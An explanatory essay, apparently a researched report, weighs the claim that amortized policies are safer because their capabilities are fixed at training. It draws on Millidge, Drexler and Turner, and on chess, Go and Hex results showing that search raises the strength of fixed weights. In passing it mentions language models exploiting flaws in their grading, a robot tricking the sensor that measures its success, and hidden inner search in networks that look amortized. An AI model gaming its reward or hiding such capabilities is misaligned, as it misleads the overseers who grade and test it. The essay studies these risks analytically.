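# The argument that amortized policies have capabilities fixed at training time and are therefore safer

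## What is an amortized policy, and how does it differ from a system that searches?

An amortized policy is a neural network trained to map a situation directly to an action. The computationally demanding work of finding good actions takes place during training. Given a new case, the trained network runs a fixed calculation and acts on the result. A traditional chess program instead does most of its computation when choosing a move. It uses the rules of chess and a way of scoring positions to search through a great many possible continuations.

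To amortize a cost is to spread it out over time. An amortized policy spreads a large amount of training computation over all its later answers, each of which takes little computation of its own. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, traces the term to variational inference, a family of statistical methods that turn an intractable probability calculation into an optimization problem. Other fields had been using much the same approach under other names. AI safety researchers took up the distinction between amortized policies and systems that search because of a claim that an amortized policy is safer once its training has been overseen and finished.

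### Some vocabulary

A policy is a rule that determines what a system does next based on what it observes. A thermostat's policy might be to turn on the heat when the temperature is below 19 degrees. In modern AI, the policy is usually a neural network, a long series of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights.

Training sets the network's weights. A program gives the network an example, measures how bad the output is, adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the output, and repeats this a huge number of times. The training distribution consists of the situations in the training examples and how often each occurs. The weights normally don't change after release.

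A forward pass is one run of an input through the network. In a standard network, hard and easy questions pass through the same layers, so a question doesn't get extra computation just because it is hard. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It makes one forward pass for each token it writes, adds that token to the text, and runs again. Its context is the text available to it at any moment, including instructions, documents and its reply so far. Inference compute is the computation used to run a trained system, as opposed to training it.

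### Two ways of choosing an action

Write s for a situation, a for an action the system could take, and U(s, a) for a score that says how good the action is in that situation. Direct optimization means choosing

$$a^*(s) = \arg\max_a U(s,a)$$

that is, the action with the highest score, computed afresh for each situation. The system need not have met anything like s before, provided that U still gives sensible scores there. Real systems can seldom try every action. They search some part of the possibilities, and more inference compute buys a larger part.

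Amortized optimization moves the search into training. Take a collection D of cases x, each with a known good answer y*, and a network f whose weights are φ. Training looks for the weights that make the average loss as small as possible, where the loss L measures how far the network's answer is from the good one:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_\varphi \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)\sim D}\left[L\big(f_\varphi(x),\, y^*\big)\right]$$

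After training, each new case takes one evaluation of f, which doesn't use the score U. Amos's tutorial defines a fully amortized model by this lack of access to the objective. Such a model therefore can't check its own answer against the objective. If the objective changes, a searching system needs only the new U, while a fully amortized policy generally needs new training, unless the goal was already one of its inputs.

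The "known good answers" in the formula above can come from human demonstrations or from a slow solver run beforehand. Training can also do without them by adjusting the weights so that the network's own outputs score well on average. Many reinforcement learning methods, where a system learns from rewards, work this way, so an amortized policy is not limited to copying what somebody has already done.

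### A straight line that squares numbers

Suppose the task is to return x squared, the training cases are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the learned function must be a straight line. The line with the smallest average squared error on that range is x − 1/6. Finding this line takes some work, but using it takes one subtraction. It is tolerably accurate within the training range. At x = 0.5 it gives 0.33 instead of 0.25, and it is never off by more than 0.17.

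At x = 3 the line gives 2.83, but the true value is 9. Nothing in the calculation reveals the error, since it still takes one subtraction and is just as fast. The answer is too small because the line is straight and the curve bends upward. A wigglier function fitted to the same range could overshoot just as badly. Large errors are likely far from the training data, but they aren't necessarily on the cautious side.

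If the system also computes a little at the time of use, taking three corrective steps that each halve the remaining error, its answer goes from 2.83 to 5.92, then 7.46, then 8.23. The line's slope and intercept, which correspond to the weights, have not changed since training ended, yet the system gets much closer to the right answer on a case far outside its training.

The squaring example is unrealistic in one respect, because halving the error requires measuring it, and anyone who can measure the error can simply compute the square. In many real problems, checking a candidate answer is far easier than finding one. A filled-in sudoku, for example, takes a minute to verify. Repairing an answer at the time of use helps most on problems like these.

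### The amortization gap

The shortfall of the quick answer has a name. In the notation above, the amortization gap for a situation s is

$$U\big(s,a^*(s)\big) - U\big(s,f_\varphi(s)\big)$$

the score of the best answer minus the score of the network's answer. The term comes from Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*. A variational autoencoder is a model that learns to compress data such as images into short codes and to regenerate the data from the codes. One of its networks, the encoder, looks at an image and guesses a probability distribution over codes for it. One could instead work out the best distribution for each image separately, by optimization, and Cremer and colleagues did this for samples of images to see how much the encoder's guesses were losing.

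The total loss has two parts. One arises because even the best distribution of the permitted shape doesn't match the true one, so more searching within that shape can't reduce it. The other, the amortization gap, arises because the encoder fails to find that best distribution. With a simple family of distributions, the amortization gap was 1.34 of 2.77 nats (a unit of log-probability) on handwritten digits, 4.22 of 7.28 on pictures of clothing, and 37.47 of 52.22 on simplified colour photographs, so its share grew as the images got harder. A larger encoder reduced the gap on clothing from 4.22 to 3.09.

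These measurements used images from the training set. A network with limited capacity loses some accuracy even on familiar inputs, because it must handle every input with the same set of weights.

In return, amortization is faster. Amos timed an encoder of this type on a batch of 1,024 digit images and found it roughly 25,000 times faster than solving for the same quality of answer from scratch, taking about 0.4 milliseconds instead of 8 seconds (the rounded times give 20,000). That much-quoted figure is for an image model, and the gain for policies was smaller. A network that takes 45 readings from a simulated humanoid and outputs 17 joint torques was about 1,000 times faster than step-by-step optimization in one test and 700 times faster in another.

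Amos also acknowledges that amortization works best on a well-defined family of similar problems and typically can't match standard solvers when a task demands high accuracy. If the network's answers can be checked quickly, the system can pass the cases it got wrong to a slower solver.

### Does more computation close the gap?

*Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization* (Marino, Piché and colleagues, 2020) gives a reason not to assume that the gap is performance anyone could gain by adding inference compute. The paper studies simulated robots that learn to hop, walk and run. The usual policy network for such a robot takes the current state and outputs a distribution over actions in one pass. Marino and colleagues built a version that revises its distribution five times per action, each time using the direction in which the estimated reward rises. It matched or beat the one-pass network across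 their tasks.

Giving the trained agent five further revisions at test time shrank the estimated amortization gap but generally did not raise the reward the robots actually earned, and on two tasks the reward fell slightly. Adding fifty optimization steps to an ordinary one-pass policy also made no noticeable difference to reward.

More optimization at test time reliably raised the agent's estimate of its future reward but did little for its actual performance. The agent has no direct access to its future reward, so it optimizes a learned estimate, and a stronger optimizer is better at finding actions whose estimated reward is too high. Extra optimization steps during training did generally help, because the agent then tried the actions it had picked and the results could correct the estimate.

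How much a trained system gains from extra computation when it is used depends heavily on whether something can reliably score its attempts. In the squaring example, the corrective steps worked because the error signal was exact. The rules of chess are also exact, but learned guesses about a robot's prospects or the quality of an essay are not.

### Hybrid systems

Many practical systems are hybrids of the two methods, using a trained network to guide a search at decision time. The network can propose the few options worth examining and estimate how promising a position is, so the search does not have to follow every line to the end. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, uses trained networks for both tasks.

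The straight line illustrates what the network contributes. Suppose a system squares numbers by starting with a guess and repeatedly halving the error. Starting from the line's answer instead of zero saves about one and a half steps at x = 0.5, but only about half a step at x = 3. The learned guess helps most near the training data, and the search has to do more of the computation farther away.

Recent work on robot control has made the boundary between amortized policies and search harder to draw. *LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, 2026) starts from a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after a given action. A conventional search planner uses the world model to test thousands of candidate plans. A one-pass policy skips the testing, and tends to do worse on tasks with a lot of physical contact, where the demonstrations it learned from show several ways to succeed.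 LePlanner drafts a plan, runs it through the world model, and revises it three times by a learned rule. This takes 20 steps of the world model per plan, compared with 45,000 for the search planner in the paper. LePlanner ran 3 to 49 times faster and succeeded more often on all four test tasks.

Bansal and colleagues call their controller amortized because it revises its plans a fixed number of times, using a rule learned in training. But it also simulates the consequences of those plans before it acts. Amos uses the term "semi-amortized" for models in this middle ground, which use the objective while producing an answer, usually several times.

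The distinction loosely matches the one between model-free and model-based methods in reinforcement learning. Model-free methods learn a policy or action values from experience and then act without planning, much like amortized policies. Model-based methods have a model of how the world responds and typically plan with it, as direct optimizers do. Dreamer, a well-known model-based method, shows why the match is only loose. It learns a world model and trains a policy on imagined experience inside it, but the finished policy acts without planning. Dreamer is therefore amortized for the question of what a system can do after release, which depends on how the system works in use.

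### Where language models fit

Language models usually count as amortized. In the first and largest stage of training, the formula's x is a stretch of text and y* is the token that came next. Later stages use the version of amortization that needs no known answers, rewarding whole replies that people or automatic checks judge to be good. Amos, in the lecture slides *Amortized optimization-based reasoning and AI*, treats the prompt as the situation, the response as the action, and the quality of the response as the objective. When the model replies, it ordinarily evaluates its learned function one token at a time, without computing that quality for a range of possible responses and choosing the best.

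*Iterative Amortized Inference* (Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) extends the term "amortized" to in-context learning, where a model picks up a new task from examples in its context without changing its weights. The paper classes this as "implicit" amortization, because a single trained network takes the examples and the question together and returns a prediction. The ability to adapt is therefore itself learned in training and stored in the weights.

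The term "amortized policy" fits a single forward pass best. A long reply takes thousands of passes, each with the earlier output as input, so later passes can use partial results already in the text. A developer can also add a search around the model, for instance by generating twenty replies, scoring them and keeping the best. In *Amortized Latent Steering*, Egbuna, Gaur and colleagues (2025) estimate that repeated refinement and checking takes 10 to 100 times the compute of an ordinary reply. Their method instead computes a single correction in advance, by averaging the difference between a model's internal activity in successful and unsuccessful attempts. Applying it while the model generates a reply adds a small, constant amount of computation. On two sets of mathematics problems, this did better than LatentSeek, a method that runs a new optimization for every question.

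## What exactly does the argument claim, and who makes it?

Set out in full, the argument has four steps and a conclusion:

1. After training, the weights do not change.
2. What the system does in a new situation therefore depends on how its learned function generalizes, meaning what outputs the function gives for inputs unlike those in training.
3. Learned functions do not generalize accurately far from their training distribution, so the system's behaviour stays near what its developers have already seen.
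4. The developers oversaw the training and tested the result, so they know what the system can do.

The argument's conclusion is that the system will show no large capability growth or extreme behaviour after release, and that it is safer than a system that searches for its actions. Capability growth here means that the system succeeds after release at tasks the same weights failed in testing. Extreme behaviour means behaviour that the system would have shown very rarely or never under its training conditions.

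The argument also needs the premise that the network does no search of its own. The four steps don't restrict what the fixed calculation consists of, so training might produce a network that compares possible plans against some goal as part of that calculation. Such a network would look amortized from the outside, but it could come up with a new plan in a new situation, much as a chess program does.

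### Millidge's version

The first three steps follow Beren Millidge (2022), who wrote the post *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation* while working at Conjecture, an AI safety company. Millidge thought that much of the classic writing on AI risk was about enormously powerful direct optimizers. The limiting case of such a system is AIXI, an idealized mathematical agent with unlimited computing power that picks the action with the highest expected reward.

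Millidge argues that a direct optimizer with enough compute can behave in ways that differ arbitrarily from anything it has done before. A chess program that has kept its queen safe for a thousand games will sacrifice it in the next one if a deeper search shows that this wins, because the earlier games play no part in the calculation. The main limit is the amount of computation the search needs, which grows exponentially with depth. If every position has 30 legal moves, there are 810,000 possible sequences of four moves and 729 million of six.

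Outside its training distribution, an amortized agent is only as good as its network's generalization, and Millidge considers it almost certain that current networks can't generalize accurately to situations arbitrarily far from their training. The agent also depends on its data. An amortized chess player would have to see millions of games, while a search program with enough compute can in principle reach any standard of play from the rules alone.

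Millidge then argues that, as compute grows without limit, the direct optimizer finds the best solution to its problem, while the amortized one arrives at a perfect statistical model of the solutions in its dataset, which more compute can't improve. Returns also diminish before that point, because the error of such models tends to fall as a power law. If the error were proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, for example, each tenfold increase in compute would cut the remaining error by about 11%. Millidge concludes that sudden jumps in capability from very little data are much less likely in amortized agents, which are therefore "likely much safer overall".

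The comparison isn't quite equivalent, because the direct optimizer uses its extra compute when it acts, while the amortized agent uses it in training, which produces a different set of weights. So the claim that extra compute goes into a better model of the data applies to the next network a developer trains. It leaves open what happens when someone gives more inference compute to a network already released.

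The safety claim also depends on the training data. Millidge says that better modelling should improve safety if the data make unsafe outcomes improbable, in which case the main remaining risk is misgeneralization. But language models are first trained on a large part of the internet, where people describe fraud, write malware and threaten each other. A perfect model of that text would reproduce all of it in the right contexts. Developers can filter the data and train the model further, but the safety then comes from those steps, not from amortization.

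### The textbook from 2100

Millidge illustrates the argument in a footnote about one idea for using language models in safety research. The idea was to ask a future model for a textbook from the year 2100 that explains how to solve the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Millidge argues that this cannot work even in theory.

A language model learns to predict the text in its training corpus, which contains no textbooks from 2100 but does contain present-day people's speculation about what the solution might look like. When a prompt is written as the opening of such a textbook, the most accurate prediction is more of that speculation, which may or may not be correct. A better model will imitate the speculation more faithfully, but the corpus still doesn't contain the answer.

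Millidge allows one exception, which is that the model might reach a correct solution by misgeneralizing. There could be a range of ability in which it can work out the answer but does not yet predict well enough to recognize how improbable that answer is as internet text. He expects this to become less likely, because better models should misgeneralize less.

The example is persuasive about knowledge that nobody in the corpus has. It doesn't show that a model can never do better than the people it learned from. Suppose that 70% of people answer each question in a quiz correctly. A perfect model of their answers gives the right answer a probability of 70% every time. If the system always outputs the most probable answer, it gets full marks, although a typical person gets only 70%. (This fails on questions that most people get wrong, and on the alignment textbook it fails completely.)

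The example also assumes that the model was trained only to predict text. When developers then reward correct answers, an answer that no human has written can earn a high reward, so the contents of the corpus are no longer the limit. The network is still amortized, but it has now amortized a search for rewarded answers carried out during training. How far that search can go depends on what the system tries and how well the developers can grade it.

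### How far Millidge hedged

Millidge thought advanced AI would most likely be a mostly amortized hybrid, because amortization saves so much computation, though he described himself as highly uncertain. He used humans as his model. Cognitive scientists find that people act largely out of habit when a task is familiar or their attention is divided, and that they can plan when a task is new and they have the energy for it. People also switch between habit and planning depending on the situation, whereas the hybrid programs of 2022 combined a network and a search in a fixed way.

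A postscript addresses the missing premise about inner search. For some problems, the best way to predict the solution may be to solve the problem, so training could produce a direct optimizer inside a network that appears to be amortized. In that case, Millidge writes, "we may overestimate the safety" of such systems. He thought the networks of the time made powerful inner search difficult, because a forward pass has a fixed length and no obvious way to branch and backtrack, but that larger networks or new designs might change this.

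The same postscript covers search spread over many forward passes, which is possible because a language model's later passes can read what its earlier ones wrote. Scratchpads and external memory are designed to pass information along in this way. In another footnote, Millidge describes chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, as drawing out "a very basic direct optimization or planning capability". Since that 2022 footnote, developers have made long written reasoning a normal part of how language models work.

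With these hedges, Millidge's safety claim covers only a pure amortized agent, which is not the system he expected people to build. He said this more directly in a March 2024 forum comment, writing that AI systems would probably evolve towards combinations of direct search and learned heuristics, and that most of the danger lay in these combinations rather than in simply scaling up pure generative models. Anyone who cites the 2022 post as grounds for confidence in today's AI agents is applying it to the kind of system Millidge considered more dangerous.

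### Overseen training and Drexler's services

Step 4, about oversight and testing, does not appear in Millidge's post. He did suggest that developers could, at least in theory, use scaling laws to characterize an amortized agent's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs before deployment. Scaling laws are formulas relating a network's error to its size, data and compute. One commenter doubted that laws fitted to familiar data would be very informative about unfamiliar data. The stronger version of the argument relies on people who supervised the training and know what it produced, rather than on scaling laws.

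The closest earlier argument to that version is in Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler describes advanced AI as a collection of services that each perform tasks for people, in contrast to the single self-improving agent in much of the earlier writing. He argues that learning and competence are "separable in principle and practice" and that the distinction is crucial to understanding how people might control AI. For example, engineers train a new version of an online translator in-house, check it and release it, and the released version translates without learning from its users.

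In slides hosted by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Drexler lists this separation among the features of AI services that help with safety. Another is that components perform known tasks. He also contrasts the "unprecedented, novel" experience of developing a self-directed general agent with the extensive, incremental experience of developing services.

Drexler expected capabilities to keep growing through automated research and development, outside the deployed product. The slides describe the resulting takeoff as "managed, potentially swift". In his picture, the safety comes from having people between the learning and the use.

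How well this applies to language models depends on what counts as "known tasks". A translation system has one task, and its makers can test it on thousands of sentences. A general chatbot accepts any request people can put into words, so nobody can list its tasks in advance. Drexler remarked four years later that he had envisioned specialized systems, while language models had turned out to be a single technology that can provide many services. He also thought that language models reinforced the distinction between learning and acting, because they learn so much without acting.

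However, one of the report's own headings, "The ability to learn is a capability", points to a difficulty. Training can put that capability into the weights like any other. Mittal and colleagues' account of in-context learning implies that a released network can then learn a task from examples while its weights stay the same. Learning and performance are separate in such a system only if "learning" means changing the weights.

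### Turner and DragonGod

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, gave a reason to look at the learned function instead of the training objective. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argued against the assumption that an agent trained by reinforcement learning will end up with reward as its goal. During training, reward strengthens the computations that led to it. After training, the agent runs those computations, whether or not they refer to reward.

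The usual counterargument relies on convergence theorems, which guarantee that, under certain conditions, a learning algorithm reaches the policy that collects the most reward. Turner replies that if this guarantee held for real learners, a person's own reward system could force them into drug addiction. The theorems work because a huge reward in one state raises the estimated value of the states leading to it, then of the states before those, until the agent heads there from anywhere. But the reward has this effect only if the agent visits the state, and a person who sees where the drug leads can decline to try it.

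Turner's thesis fits the first two steps of the argument well, and Millidge drew the connection himself. He described shard theory, an account of trained agents associated with Turner, as a theory of what amortized agents look like, in which they repeat and generalize behaviour that earned reward in the past. But a policy that does not pursue reward can still be unsafe, because it can generalize from rewarded behaviour to some other aim entirely. Critics also object that Turner's thesis fits only agents that don't plan, and some of them say that language models which exploit flaws in their grading are optimizing for reward. Turner accepts that AIXI would maximize reward, but he regards it as a bad way to use compute.

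The pseudonymous writer DragonGod (2023) did the most to condense Millidge's post into a doctrine. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"* compares the two kinds of system in a table. According to the table, outside the training distribution a direct optimizer "can diverge arbitrarily from previous behavior", while an amortized one is "constrained by the learned function approximator", meaning its network. DragonGod also recommends treating the two as ends of a spectrum, since sophisticated systems, including humans, seem to be hybrids.

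"Constrained by the learned function" is true of any function, even one that doubles its output with every step away from the training data. The constraint is informative only when somebody can say what the function does outside that data. A reply under DragonGod's post makes nearly the same point: an amortized policy may look like an optimizer of some objective in training and then "diverge arbitrarily far" from one on another distribution. Step 3 has the same weakness, because it moves from "does not generalize accurately" to "stays near what was seen". As the squaring example showed, an inaccurate answer can be close to the training outputs or far from them.

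The vocabulary has since spread beyond safety arguments. *A lot of wisdom is amortised optimisation*, part of an essay from October 2024, applies it to evolution and culture, where selection has produced well-adapted things without anyone thinking them through. Another example is a language model solving a mathematics problem, which the essay treats as mostly pattern-matching and memory. This view attributes the model's skill to past computation but sets no limit on what that skill might be.

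### Is "modelling a distribution" a restriction at all?

One commenter on Millidge's post objected that everything can be phrased as modelling a distribution, so the phrase can't make a system benign. The objection is easy to make exact. Take any direct optimizer with score U, however dangerous, and define a probability distribution over its actions:

$$p(a \mid s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \arg\max_{a'} U(s,a') \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

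If each situation has a single best action, a network that perfectly models the distribution of an optimizer's actions will always act as the optimizer does. The network is amortized and only models a distribution, yet it is as dangerous as the optimizer it copies.

Saying that the data will be safe only moves the problem. The commenter's example was a dataset showing exactly how a superintelligent system should solve alignment. Anyone who had this dataset could train a network to imitate it, but the hard part is obtaining the data.

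The commenter preferred to talk about a range from controllers to optimizers, and linked it to Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control*. A selection process can try many options and keep the best, whereas a control process, such as a thermostat, takes only one path. The commenter thought that current systems were very controller-like, but that people would eventually work out how to make them more like optimizers, for the same reasons they are trying to build general AI at all.

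Another reader replied that Millidge's claim can't be empty, since it rules out getting a real solution to alignment by asking for the textbook. That seems right, but the reason is that the corpus doesn't contain such a textbook. The same kind of network trained on different data would have different limits. The word "amortized" describes how a system produces its answers, so predicting which answers it will produce requires looking at the data, the training and the way the network generalizes.

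### Does unlimited compute leave the data alone?

Millidge's limiting case holds the dataset fixed while compute grows. Another commenter pointed out that in reinforcement learning, developers mostly use compute to give the agent more experience, which is its dataset. With unlimited compute, the dataset would include every outcome the agent could reach, except those its exploration method never visits. If a direct optimizer would have found some unwanted solution, the amortized agent's exploration would find it too, and the agent would learn it if the solution scored well.

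To keep the agent predictable, its developers would then have to find and remove the unwanted solutions from an enormous body of experience. The commenter asked whether that would be any easier than removing them from a direct optimizer's search. In the limit, it's hard to see why it would be. If a robot learns to score well by tricking the sensor that measures its success, somebody has to notice the trick, whether the robot found it during training or while acting.

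Before anyone uses an amortized agent, its developers can still go through its training record and test the finished network for tricks it learned. This is a practical advantage over a direct optimizer, which finds its solutions during use. The objection therefore weakens the claim that amortized systems are inherently mild more than the claim in step 4 that people can check them before release. But the checking has to succeed, and the more experience the agent has, the smaller the share of it that anyone can read.

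### Fixed weights, fixed capability and safety

The argument runs together three questions: whether the weights are fixed, whether the capability is fixed, and whether a fixed capability is safe.

Whether the weights stay fixed depends on how a developer runs the system. Most developers don't change the weights between releases, and anyone with access to the files can verify this. But amortization doesn't require fixed weights. If a developer adopted continual learning, which updates the weights from experience while the system is in use, step 1 would become false even if every answer still came from a single forward pass.

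Fixed capability is a much stronger claim. Fixed weights φ determine which output the network f gives for each input x (or the probability of each output, if the system picks outputs at random), but not which inputs it will receive, how many times somebody will run it, or what other software will do with the results. Capability, in the sense that matters for safety, is success at tasks, and it depends on all of these. In the squaring example, for instance, the corrective steps improved the answer without changing the line. Step 2 is correct about a single forward pass, but released systems rarely consist of only that.

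A system with fixed capabilities can still be unsafe. A model that could write working malware on the day of its release can still write it a year later. A fixed function can also behave well on every input its developers tried and badly on one they didn't. Fixed capabilities therefore imply safety only if the developers have found out what the system can do and what they found is acceptable. The argument's four steps include only the first of these conditions, in step 4.

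## What do chess, Go and Hex show about trained networks with and without search?

Board games offer a fairly clean test of the claim that fixed weights mean fixed capability. Researchers can rate a trained network's play without search, then add search to the same weights and compare the ratings.

### How to read the ratings

The Elo system gives each player a number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts how a game between them will go. If one player's rating is D points higher, that player's expected score (counting a win as 1 and a draw as half) is

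$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

A lead of 200 Elo points gives an expected score of about 76%, a lead of 400 about 91%, and a lead of 700 about 98%. These predictions depend only on the difference between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would not change them. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) also warns that Elo assumes that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C. This assumption is false in rock-paper-scissors, so Elo ratings are useless for that game.

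### How tree search uses a network

AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, uses Monte Carlo tree search. So does Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same design. For any position, the network in each program outputs a policy, which gives each legal move a probability, and a value, which estimates who will win.

The search builds a tree of possible continuations. For each move in the tree it stores the network's probability P, the number of visits so far N, and the average value Q of the positions reached through that move. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe one simulation roughly as follows:

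1. Starting from the current position, follow the move with the highest Q + U, where U is proportional to P/(1 + N). Repeat until the path reaches a position that the search has not evaluated yet.
2. Run the network once on that position, and store its probabilities for the moves available there.
3. Pass the network's value back along the path, adding one visit to each move and updating each average.

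After a set number of simulations, the program plays the move with the most visits. The term U is a bonus for moves with a high network probability or few visits. It shrinks with every visit, so the search keeps simulating a move only if the results are good.

Suppose there are two moves, A with probability 0.7 and B with 0.3, and values run from −1 (a loss for the player choosing) to 1 (a win). Let U equal P/(1 + N). The first simulation follows A, which has the higher probability, but the network gives the resulting position a value of −0.2. A's total drops to −0.2 + 0.35 = 0.15, so the second simulation tries B and finds a value of 0.4. B's total is now 0.55, so the third simulation goes one move deeper along B and finds 0.2, which brings B's average to 0.3. If the search stopped there, the program would play B, because it has been visited twice and A once, whereas the network alone would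 have played A.

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) also explains that a promising move may allow a strong reply, while a less obvious one may lead to better positions.

These programs also search during training. The program plays against itself, and training then adjusts the network to predict the search's visit counts and the winner of each game. The finished policy is therefore an amortized version of a search. (Researchers have found signs of look-ahead inside such networks, though *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned preferences can override it. "Without search" here means without a search program around the network.)

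### Imitating a chess engine

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how much of a search-based chess engine's skill a network can learn. They took 10 million human games from Lichess, an online chess site, and had the engine Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning for each legal move in every position. This produced about 15 billion scored moves and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish 24 years. They then trained a network with 270 million weights to predict the scores.

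The program runs the network on each legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted score. This is technically a small search over a learned score, but it never examines the opponent's replies, so any foresight must come from the network's predictions.

In a tournament among chess programs, the network reached a rating of 2299. Stockfish, with the time limit used to make the training data, reached 2711. With that rating gap, the network would score on average about 9% of the points in a match against the engine it imitates. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Memorization can't explain that result, because only 1.3% of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data.

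In completely won positions, the network predicted a winning chance close to 100% for many moves, so the program could switch between winning plans without finishing any of them, and it sometimes drew or even lost. A search that finds a forced checkmate doesn't have this problem. As a workaround, Ruoss and colleagues had the program play Stockfish's choice among the five best moves when all five scored above 99% and Stockfish confirmed this.

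Their impact statement makes a short version of the safety argument. They argue that this kind of training needs a strong engine to begin with and is "unlikely to significantly outperform the oracle" (the engine), so it has little potential to introduce unknown capabilities quickly. They contrast it with self-play and reinforcement learning, where this reassurance does not apply. The argument holds for a network that copies one strong player and runs without search, since even a perfect copy only matches the original.

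The 412-point gap applies to this network, not to amortization in general. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) presents a network better suited to the geometry of the board. It chose its moves in a single pass and reached 2347, on a scale that sets the earlier network at 2299, with about a thirtieth of that network's computation.

### The same weights with and without search

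Stockfish and its imitator are different systems, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of search. The same tournament also included AlphaZero and Leela in three forms each:

| Program | Policy only | Value of each resulting position | 400 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

The weights are the same across each row of the table. Going from the policy alone to 400 simulations adds 693 Elo points for AlphaZero and 566 for Leela, so the version with search should score about 98% and 96%, respectively, against the version without it. Looking only one move ahead (the middle column) adds 215 and 126 Elo points over the policy alone.

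The puzzle results fit the definition of capability growth almost exactly. AlphaZero's policy solved 56.1% of the 10,000 puzzles, and AlphaZero with search solved 95.6%. The same weights, run inside a larger program, therefore solved at least 3,950 puzzles that the policy alone did not. On a sample of opening positions, search increased AlphaZero's time per move from 4.5 milliseconds to 293.

How a program spends its time also matters. Ruoss and colleagues entered Stockfish twice, once with 50 milliseconds for each legal move and once with 1.5 seconds for the whole position, which is about the same total time. Stockfish's rating was 224 points higher in the second case, where it could spend more of its time on the moves that looked important.

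Today's strongest chess programs combine a trained network with search. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that a better network added over 100 rating points to Leela, which went on to beat Stockfish in major computer tournaments. A new release of a major engine rarely gains more than 50 points.

### Why 2895 and 2711 don't belong on one scale

Ruoss and colleagues' network also played blitz (fast chess) on Lichess, only against humans, and earned a rating of 2895. In the tournament among programs, the same network was rated 2299, and Stockfish, the engine it was trained to copy, was rated 2711. The network's Lichess rating can't be compared with Stockfish's tournament rating because the two come from different pools of opponents.

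A rating measures results against a particular pool of opponents. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons why the network's rating against humans differs from its rating against bots. Humans tend to resign lost games, while bots play on and benefit when the network fails to complete the win. Bots may also punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely. And since most humans on Lichess rarely play bots, few games connect the two sets of ratings.

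The 2895 rating led people to describe the network as a grandmaster. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) avoids that word because online ratings are much higher than over-the-board ratings, and nobody has tested these networks at classical time controls, where players have hours for a game.

### AlphaGo Zero

The best-known comparison of this kind is from 2017, in Go. AlphaGo Zero started from random play and learned without human games (DeepMind, 2017). Silver and colleagues gave the complete program, with search, an Elo rating of 5,185 after its 40 days of training, and rated a player that took the network's most probable move at 3,055.

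Without search, the network was slightly weaker than the version of AlphaGo, rated 3,144, that beat the European champion in 2015. With five seconds of search per move, the same weights were far stronger than the version, rated 3,739, that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016.

The gap of 2,130 points implies odds of over 200,000 to 1, which nobody could check by playing the two against each other. The gap was estimated from a series of games linking them through programs of intermediate strength, so its exact size is less certain than the fact that it is very large. These Go ratings also aren't on the same scale as the chess ratings above.

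### How much training is a search worth?

Jones measured how much search can make up for less training in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. He trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 snapshots during training, and had them play each other. On the 9×9 board, he also varied the size of the search during play from 1 node (a position in the search tree) to 512.

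Each tenfold increase in training compute could replace about a fifteenfold increase in test-time compute, until the search was down to one node. If a network needed to search 225 nodes per move to reach a certain rating, a network with ten times the training compute would need about 15 nodes, and one with a hundred times would need a single node, which means no search. Training beyond that point would make the player stronger but could not reduce the search any further.

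More search can also substitute for more training, which matters more for the safety argument. Someone who has the finished weights but can't retrain them can raise the search from 15 nodes to 225 and get roughly the improvement that ten times the training would have produced. In the steep part of Jones's curves, ten times the training compute added about 500 Elo points, so each doubling of the search adds something like 130.

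More search can substitute for training only up to a point. Jones found that for any one snapshot of a network, strength follows an S-shaped curve as the search grows, rising steeply in the middle and flattening at the top. In principle, an exhaustive search plays Hex perfectly whatever network guides it, but that would take vastly more than 512 nodes, so at realistic search sizes a poor network limits what search can achieve.

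Jones had expected a given improvement to take much less compute at test time than in training, and he was surprised that the amounts were so close. His explanation is that a search has to optimize for only one position, whereas training has to optimize over the whole distribution.

The smooth curves are somewhat reassuring. Search raises the capability of a Hex network with fixed weights, but a developer who measured the network's strength at 1, 8 and 64 nodes could make a reasonable forecast of its strength at 512.

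### What happens on unfamiliar boards?

The argument's third step is that learned functions do not generalize accurately far from their training data. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested this in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They removed from Ruoss and colleagues' data every board with more pieces of one type than a game starts with, such as three white queens, and every board where one side has two bishops on squares of the same colour. Both can arise in real games when a pawn reaches the far side and becomes another piece.

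They trained a 270-million-weight network on the rest to output Stockfish's preferred move directly, without blocking illegal moves. They then tested it on the missing types, on shuffled starting positions, and on artificial boards with up to 15 white knights.

| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Familiar game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
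| Puzzles of the removed types | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
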